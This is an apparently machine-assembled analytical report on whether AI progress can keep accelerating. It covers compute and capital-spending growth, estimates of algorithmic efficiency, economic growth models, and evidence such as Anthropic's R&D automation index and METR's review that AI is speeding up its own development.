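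Shrinking gains in loss can still produce steady growth in time horizons. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Ten times the compute multiplied the 50% time horizon by about 2.8 at both small and large scales, with some levelling off at the top. At that rate, increasing compute fivefold each year would double the horizon about once a year. METR measured doubling times of seven months or less, so other improvements must have contributed too.

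### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2024, developers mainly scaled pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models, starting with o1-preview, also rely heavily on compute for reinforcement learning and for writing out their reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Users can get better results by paying for more written reasoning.

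Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, though each answer costs much more. Compute that grows fivefold a year takes about 17 months to grow tenfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho says that too few companies publish their reinforcement-learning compute for anyone to tell how fast it is growing. He adds that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Plotting capability against pre-training compute therefore leaves out part of what developers are paying for.

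Longer reasoning also requires more chips to serve users. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the raw computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Epoch had found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Successful AI products can therefore take up chips that would otherwise train the next model, although they also bring in money to buy more.

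### More chips, better chips and longer training

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) tracks the leading clusters, which are groups of chips that work together. The table combines its results with estimates from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 |
| Performance of leading clusters | 2.5 |
| Hardware cost of leading clusters | 1.9 |
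| Power needed by leading clusters | 2.0 |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4 |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 |
| New AI computing capacity worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5 |

Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6 for the first figure. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The growth began before language models. Since 2010, the training compute of AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year, mostly because developers spent more.

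Most of the growth in cluster performance came from higher spending. If performance grows 2.5-fold a year and cost grows 1.9-fold, performance per dollar grows by a factor of $2.5/1.9$, or about 1.32. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 70 percent of the growth in performance, and better performance per dollar accounts for the other 30 percent. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which is much too slow to sustain the growth in training compute on its own.

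Training compute has grown faster than cluster performance partly because companies train for longer. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. It expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

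### Seven trillion dollars in 2030

Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon spent 410 billion dollars on capital equipment and buildings in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. By April 2026 they planned to spend up to 725 billion that year, as reported in Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. That is an increase of 77 percent. Four more such years would give

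$$725 \times 1.77^4 \approx 7{,}100 \text{ billion dollars in 2030}$$

US GDP was about 31 trillion dollars in 2025. The table assumes that it grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation.

| Year | Capital spending at 77% growth (trillion dollars) | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.7 | 2% |
| 2027 | 1.3 | 4% |
| 2028 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 2029 | 4.0 | 11% |
| 2030 | 7.1 | 18% |

These companies also build outside the United States, and some of their spending is unrelated to AI, so the percentages only indicate scale. Even so, four companies would be investing nearly a fifth of the output of the world's largest economy. The physical quantities are just as hard to believe. According to The Information, Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as 50 billion dollars. At that price, 7.1 trillion dollars would buy 142 gigawatts in a single year.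 The consulting firm McKinsey projects that data centres worldwide could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, requiring nearly 7 trillion dollars of investment over the whole period until then.

Analysts already expect slower growth. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to 1,163 billion dollars on capital investment in 2027, about 60 percent above the four companies' plan for 2026. The 77 percent trend could continue for another year or two, but it is very unlikely to last four.

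### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Developers can also improve a model without more chips by using better algorithms or better training data. Researchers measure such progress by how much less training compute a given capability takes each year, and their estimates differ widely:

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
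| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) | Scores from many benchmarks on one scale | 6-fold |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | Models of 2023–2025, including training after pre-training | 16- to 60-fold |

The estimates differ partly because MIRI measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute. They can do this by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to match an old capability, but does not by itself let a developer surpass the best existing model. The estimates also cover different periods, and only the later ones include some of the gains from reinforcement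 learning.

The methods are also fragile. One approach draws a line through the models that reached a given score with the least compute at each date, often using only a few models. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extending that single comparison for a year gives a gain of $5^{12}$, or 244 million-fold. The other main approach fits a statistical model that assumes every company has equally good algorithms at any given date. Companies with more compute may also have better algorithms, in which case the method can attribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill has argued that, because of this bias, true progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of these estimates. The choice of test also matters, because compute growth alone brings old models within reach of an easy target but not a hard one.

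Ho's own best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Prices provide a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that paper attributes about a threefold fall a year to algorithms, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and looking only at open models, whose prices are less distorted by competition.

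Time horizons give another estimate of algorithmic progress. Given the growth in compute, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that algorithms must have improved about 3.5-fold a year to explain METR's original seven-month doubling time. By the same relationship, the 110-day doubling time reported in November 2026 would require training compute and algorithms together to improve about 160-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold, algorithms would account for about 32-fold. This figure depends on an exponent estimated from two older model families, but it suggests that something other than pre-training compute drove the recent acceleration, with reinforcement learning the obvious candidate.

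### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates assume that an algorithm saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency 7.9-fold at small scale, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Including published estimates for other innovations raised the total to about 76-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement from 2012 to 2023.

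Most of the missing improvement seems to come from two changes that help more as compute grows. In the first, developers replaced the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. If the reducible loss falls as $C^{-b_1}$ for the old design and $C^{-b_2}$ for the new one, the new design's saving grows as

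$$\text{efficiency gain} \propto C^{\,1-b_1/b_2}$$

If $b_1 = 0.08$ and $b_2 = 0.10$, for example, the gain is proportional to $C^{0.2}$, so 100,000 times the compute makes the gain ten times as large without any new invention. The second change came from Hoffmann's paper, which showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used.

Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that early transformers were 352 times as efficient as LSTMs, and that a better balance between model size and data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain, and smaller improvements account for the rest. At small scale, the researchers estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute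 to Moore's law.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the design used for comparison. In one example, a series of ever larger transformers with one added innovation improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the advantage stays at a factor of two, so the measured progress is zero. A company can therefore keep recording exponential gains over an old design after its current one has stopped improving.

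Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than $10^{17}$ operations, while the conclusions are extrapolated to budgets up to a million times larger. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for changes in the scaling exponents and found that they contributed little, although it used published results rather than controlled experiments. Data may explain much of the rest, since companies now filter and synthesise training text and spend billions of dollars on it, though Gundlach and colleagues did not test this.

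*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large scales and illustrates an extreme case with

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling $A$ alone changes nothing, while doubling both raises capability to 400. But it also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected compute to grow. If compute stopped growing, they could look for improvements that work at a fixed scale. Nobody has yet had to find out how many of those exist.

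### Power, memory, data and finance

In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the demand in the tens of gigawatts. Pilz's team expects the leading cluster alone to need 9 gigawatts in June 2030 if the trends it found continue, 30 times as much as xAI's Colossus needed in March 2025. Few locations can supply that much power, so companies may have to spread a training run over several sites.

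Mint reports that demand from AI has also caused a shortage of memory chips and driven up their prices, and that electricity, fibre-optic cable and suitable land are in short supply too. Meta raised its 2026 budget partly because components had become more expensive. Some of the growth in capital spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more computing power.

Data could limit pre-training even if chips do not. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, developers make the best use of compute by increasing model size and data in about equal proportion, so data must grow with the square root of compute. Four years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 625 and require 25 times as much text. The amount of text people write does not grow that fast. Developers can generate synthetic text or shift compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, but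 both work best where a program can check the result.

The companies can no longer pay for all this from current income. Their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 came to 496.7 billion dollars, nearly all of the 498 billion their operations brought in, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had 144 billion left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent 45.2 billion more than their operations earned, while Microsoft had 18.6 billion left over. After the results, the four companies lost almost 900 billion dollars in market value.

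These companies and Oracle together issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. Borrowing can pay for several more years of growth, but lenders will expect AI revenue to grow along with the debt.

### Whether scaling can continue to 2030

Epoch AI's report on AI in 2030 judged that each of the main obstacles to scaling can probably be overcome. The best argument for continued scaling is that frontier training still uses a small part of the world's resources. Pilz's team projects that the leading cluster of 2030 will cost 200 billion dollars, less than a third of what four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the world total if they take a larger share.

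New money is also arriving. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the company's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on AI compute. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, plans to raise its investment from 88 billion dollars in 2026 to 278 billion in 2027.

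But developers can take a larger share only for a while. If the three developers start with a quarter of the world's AI compute and increase their own fivefold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, they would need all of it after about two years. A single training run could grow for longer by taking compute from experiments and users, which account for most of a developer's use.

New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sustaining even the slower rate would require spending to rise about 1.9-fold a year if performance per dollar improves by 32 percent a year. At that pace from 2026, spending would exceed 9 trillion dollars by 2030. With capital spending on AI already close to a trillion dollars a year, Epoch AI thinks much faster chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

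Clusters will therefore likely be larger in 2030, and a leading cluster could plausibly keep growing at its 2.5-fold pace until then. Fivefold growth in training compute is much harder to sustain, and growth in worldwide capacity will probably have to slow before the end of the decade unless chips start to improve much faster.

### What slower growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the consequences with a simple model. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for those experiments:

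$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $E$ is experimental compute, $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find and $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help. When $E$ grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. Growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency then slows together, and the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to that of compute. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

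They applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending plans from 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those plans, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years at 80 percent reliability, because that milestone is further off and more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period. Allowing for human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

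Progress has since been faster than their starting trend. In a version with diminishing returns to compute, a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late, but GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week in September 2026. This is strong evidence against that version. The proportional rule has not been tested, because compute growth has not yet slowed enough to test it. The table applies the rule to METR's latest doubling time, assuming that fivefold growth in compute produced that doubling time.

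| Growth in compute a year | How it might happen | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Training trend continues | 110 days |
| 2.5-fold | Compute grows only as fast as leading clusters have | about 6 months |
| 1.65-fold | Spending rises by 25% a year | about 12 months |
| 1.32-fold | Spending stays flat and only chips improve | about 21 months |

Even in the slowest case, the horizon grows exponentially, but it multiplies by about 5 over four years, compared with about 10,000 at the latest pace. The real slowdown could be sharper if part of the recent acceleration was a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. It could also be milder, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits algorithmic research, which rules out any acceleration from AI systems that do the research themselves.

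## Evidence on AI speeding up its own development

AI systems already write code and run experiments for the people building their successors, whereas better steam engines did little to help engineers design the next ones. This is the main reason people give for expecting AI to improve faster than earlier technologies. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. His argument doesn't account for the possibility that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or for research's need for things that intelligence can't supply, such as chips and time for experiments.

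### The idea production function

Economists often describe research with an idea production function:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = S^{\lambda}A^{\varphi}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A$ | Level that the technology has reached, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms |
| $S$ | Research effort |
| $\lambda$ | How much extra progress comes from extra effort at a given moment |
| $\varphi$ | How much existing knowledge helps or hinders further progress |

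If $\lambda$ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by 62 percent instead of 100, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work. If $\varphi$ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier, and if it is negative, new ones get harder because researchers have used up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $S^{\lambda}A^{\varphi-1}$. The shape of the growth curve then depends on how research effort changes.

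| Research effort | Growth rate of $A$ | Example with $\lambda = 0.7$, $\varphi = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Proportional to $A^{\varphi-1}$ | Halves each time $A$ quadruples |
| Grows exponentially at rate $n$ | Settles at $\lambda n/(1-\varphi)$ | 1.4 times the growth rate of effort |
| Proportional to $A$ | Proportional to $A^{\lambda+\varphi-1}$ | Doubles each time $A$ multiplies by 32 |

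Effort proportional to $A$ represents an AI system that does its own research, so a better system does more research. Growth is then superexponential if $\lambda + \varphi$ exceeds 1, as in the example, where the sum is 1.2. If $A$ initially grows at a rate of tripling every year, the formula makes it infinite after about four and a half years, so a real technology would have to stop following the formula before then. If the sum were 0.8, AI research would still speed up progress compared with a fixed human team, but the growth rate would halve each time $A$ grew 32-fold.

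Historical growth rates can indicate whether a technology meets the condition $\lambda + \varphi > 1$. When $\varphi$ is below 1, this is the same as $\lambda/(1-\varphi) > 1$, and that ratio is the growth rate of $A$ divided by the growth rate of research effort when both rates are steady. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort on chips, while crop yields grew only about a quarter as fast as research effort on seeds. Chips would therefore have met the condition for superexponential growth if extra transistors had automatically become extra chip designers, but crops would not have met it however much food went to plant breeders.

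### Ten thousand years of faster growth

Before modern times, population growth may have been part of such a loop, since better farming fed more people and more people had more ideas. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes several attempts to fit this history. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the time of Jesus and predicted, apparently in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In 1993 Michael Kremer used population figures covering a million years and explained their growth through technology. In 2000 Robin Hanson was the first to study economic output over such a long period.

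Roodman used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. To see why output might accelerate, suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. Investment is now four times as large, so it adds four units to each input. Each input grows from two units to six, and output rises to 36. Output therefore multiplies by four in the first generation and by nine in the second.

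David Roodman fitted a model with this kind of feedback, plus random shocks, and found that world output would most likely become infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* puts the forecast in more practical terms, as a 50 percent chance that output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

Roodman then tested the model by forecasting each value using only earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulated histories, while all four values since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. His projections imply growth of roughly 4.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019 and 8 percent by 2026. World output actually grew by 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, doubling over that period.

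Falling population growth plausibly caused the slowdown. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, because richer families have fewer children. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the last 150 years. In the idea production function, $S$ once rose with $A$ but no longer does. AI could restore this connection, because a company can use its income to buy chips that run more AI researchers.

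The long-run fits are therefore evidence that such a loop can exist, but poor evidence about when AI might create one. Their early data are also mostly guesses. The first value in Roodman's series is an estimated four million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400, so until about 1800 the output figures mostly reflect population. Roodman also does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that production can use up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed.

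### Weak links

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate. Economists who doubt that this will happen soon usually point to the tasks that haven't been automated. By Amdahl's law, these tasks limit the speedup from AI, just as the parts of a program that can't run in parallel limit the speedup from extra processor cores. The table shows how many times faster the whole job gets if AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work and nothing can substitute for the rest.

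| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Speeding up the tasks AI already does soon adds almost nothing unless AI also takes over more of the remaining tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix almost instantly but still need a person to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that still need people, which he calls weak links.

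In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) applied this idea to the US economy and found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and it accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Unlike separate performance curves, this explanation connects machines and computers. Rapid progress in computing raises total output only to the extent that computers take over more tasks.

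Two papers give forecasts for AI that they describe as preliminary and that vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a result in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In its fastest scenario, where everything improves as quickly as chips have, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then because it forecasts much earlier automation.

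Both sides can accept Amdahl's law and still disagree about $f$. Past automation spread slowly because engineers had to build a new machine for each task, which a general AI system might make unnecessary. But an AI company could automate 99 percent of its research and still have to wait for the last 1 percent.

### Compute for experiments

The chips that researchers need to test their ideas are a weak link in AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other work outside final training runs, and that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing models.

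Suppose a company adds AI agents until it has 100 times as many researchers but gets no more compute. If researchers can partly make up for limited experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully, a standard production formula with a one-third share for labour gives a 4.6-fold increase in research effort ($100^{1/3}$). If nothing can replace experiments, Amdahl's law gives a 1.5-fold increase. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used AI companies' data to estimate which case is closer to reality, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying research teams' staff and compute, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

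AI companies could also escape the limit by earning more from better systems and spending the revenue on chips for training, experiments and agents. They already do this, but the process can only move as fast as companies build chip factories and power plants, so capability gains that depended on it would be much slower than gains from better algorithms alone.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

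Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what economic statistics should look like if growth were about to accelerate sharply. In his model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. The standard measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is above 1 if an input's share of spending rises as it gets cheaper. *Failed Singularity Model* reports one simulation in which the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more effective each year and $\sigma$ is 1.25. Economic growth speeds up in this simulation even though the pace of innovation doesn't increase.

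The change is slow because capital gains its share gradually:

$$\frac{\text{capital's share of income}}{\text{labour's share of income}} \propto \left(\frac{\tilde K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Here $\tilde K$ is effective capital and $L$ is labour. With $\sigma = 1.25$ the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital must grow 32-fold to double the ratio. If effective capital grew 10 percent a year, capital's share would take 36 years to rise from a third to a half.

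Nordhaus tested whether a singularity was approaching using six predictions, including that productivity growth would be rising and that capital's share of income would be moving toward 100 percent. The data contradicted four of the six. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

These tests are good evidence that computers had not set off an economic explosion by the 2010s, but they are less useful as an early warning about AI. National productivity statistics vary by more than a percentage point from year to year, so a small industry could double its rate of progress several times before the change was visible in them. The tests would also miss what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms and at other work that a program can check, but not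 at most of the work that people pay for.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Their condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They estimate that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. The last factor, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when algorithmic efficiency multiplies by $e$, or about 2.7. They estimate it at 6.5. The remaining factor, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. It must therefore exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15 percent.

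An estimate of the actual value starts from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent that the condition requires. The true figure is probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate such gains and because making people more productive does not provide more compute. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which gives 2 to 4 percent per point.

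This conclusion depends on several uncertain numbers. The threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only pre-training. If Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold is right and research effort still triples, the required value drops to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

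An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. For example, if the last four points had together doubled researchers' productivity, each would have raised it by 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing, so their result is better evidence about 2025 and early 2026 than about the months since.

AI's contribution to its own development can greatly speed up progress even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, and expresses the result as a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.8 further improvements of the same size in the next generation of models. Those lead to 0.64, and so on, for a total of five times the original gain. Progress would be fast, but it would die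 down without new effort from people. If the reproduction number were slightly above 1, improvements would compound indefinitely. The difference might not be visible for several generations, so one fast or slow year cannot show whether the number is above 1.

Acceleration can also be temporary. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, total efficiency only about doubles. Progress would speed up for a while, then return to its old rate until AI learned to improve the other process. Some improvements also have a limit, since software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast.

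### Anthropic's measurements of its own research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much research AI does. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At level 0, people do everything; at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction; at level 4, it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises; and at level 5, it works without human involvement. Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work at level 4.

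The company divided its research into 378 kinds of task, and Claude models rated them from internal records. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the share of work that Claude led rose as follows:

| Month in 2026 | March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share led by Claude | 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work Anthropic measured in August, but none of it was fully autonomous. When Anthropic compared the automated ratings behind these figures with ratings by its staff, they matched exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members matched exactly only 35 percent of the time. The automated ratings therefore seem at least as consistent as people's,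 but both the data and the check come from Anthropic.

The share of work AI does also doesn't show how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, since AI also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or smaller, since people must check the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

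The evidence from code output is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. One argument in the discussion of a post by Kwa on what this implies for researchers is that if other work took up half of their time and nothing could substitute for it, their code output should have at most doubled, even if writing code took no time. An eightfold rise would then be evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it could also mean that people write more code of lower value when writing it takes almost no effort.

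Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that AI that designs its own successor does not yet exist and is not inevitable. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey behind that conclusion was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

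### Outside evidence

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic using internal data, scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary of the 5 November report, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup, mainly by helping researchers rather than by working alone. On a logarithmic scale, that share amounts to progress about 1.7 times as fast ($2^{0.8}$). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup.

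Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's internal ECI scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. When METR included other companies' models, the rate of increase was only 1.4 times the earlier rate. This lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, as Naam believes it partly was, but it is too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models to the tests.

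GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 points on Epoch AI's index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia. That is an increase of about 19 points a year, roughly 1.3 times the earlier rate of 15. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but this rough estimate is at the low end of METR's range.

METR's access makes its judgment more independent than the index, but nobody else can verify that judgment. Anthropic did not publish most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

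*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a study run outside the AI companies, tested leading AI agents on the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

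Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and authors may be too harsh on approaches unlike their own. Still, the results fit other evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that in companies' own tests, models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise something measurable, but often fail at complex debugging. Agents also seem to run out of improvements quickly when they optimise alone. But Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. If that result holds outside the company, it would weaken the argument that judgement will remain a bottleneck.

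### What would settle the disagreement

At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some experts regarded AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software, while others thought extreme acceleration was possible. In a METR survey published that August, the median superforecaster gave an 8 percent chance, and the median expert 20 percent, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029.

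Some forecasters now expect an explosion much sooner. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Five days after METR's November report, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, updated its forecasts. Globaia reports that all six authors now expect an AI system in 2027 that can do all of an AI company's coding and choose research directions as well as its best researchers. In August, even the most optimistic of them had given less than a 4 percent chance of progress as fast as METR found. They call their new analysis highly preliminary, and their forecasts depend heavily on one company's results.

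Critics at the publication Scheme point out that a one-time jump, perhaps from a larger training run, would explain METR's data equally well. If the real speedup is only 1.2- to 1.5-fold, they expect superintelligence around 2030 rather than 2027.

The two explanations predict different amounts of progress in 2027. If the jump happened once and the new pace holds, the year should see about as much progress as two years did at the old rate, or some 30 points on Anthropic's version of the ECI. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years of progress at the old rate, which would be 60 to 75 points.

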